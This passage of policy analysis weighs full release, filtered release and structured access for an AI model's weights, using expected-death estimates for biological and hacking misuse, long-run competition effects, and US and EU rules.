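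The biological test matters more if the developer has already trained the model without a filter and can't afford to retrain it. The main choice is then between full release and structured access. At 8,000 lives per study, full release is better only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 24%. A better test that lowered the estimate from 30% to 20% would change the decision. DNA screening that stopped half of all attempts would also change it, because it would cut the expected deaths from full release to 15,000 and raise its net benefit to 33,000 lives.

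The hacking estimate hardly affects this case. At the higher research value, the model would have to add $18 billion of damage a year before structured access was better than a filtered release, even if every $1 million of damage counted as a life lost. If the model were instead strong at hacking and weak in biology, the developer would gain little from filtering out virology and would have to look first at how quickly defenders can repair their systems.

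Long-run effects could easily reverse this result. If publishing the filtered model made competition closer and raised the share of people killed by later AI by just 0.000225 percentage points, the 18,000 additional deaths would cancel its advantage over structured access. A leading company whose weights would reveal new methods has more reason to worry about this than a developer months behind the frontier, so two developers with identical test results might reasonably choose different policies.

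In the United States, the developer could apparently publish the model without consulting the kind of impartial body that Greenblatt wants to make such decisions. In the EU, it would have to assess and reduce the risk before publishing if the model counted as posing systemic risk, but the Act leaves much of that judgement to the developer.
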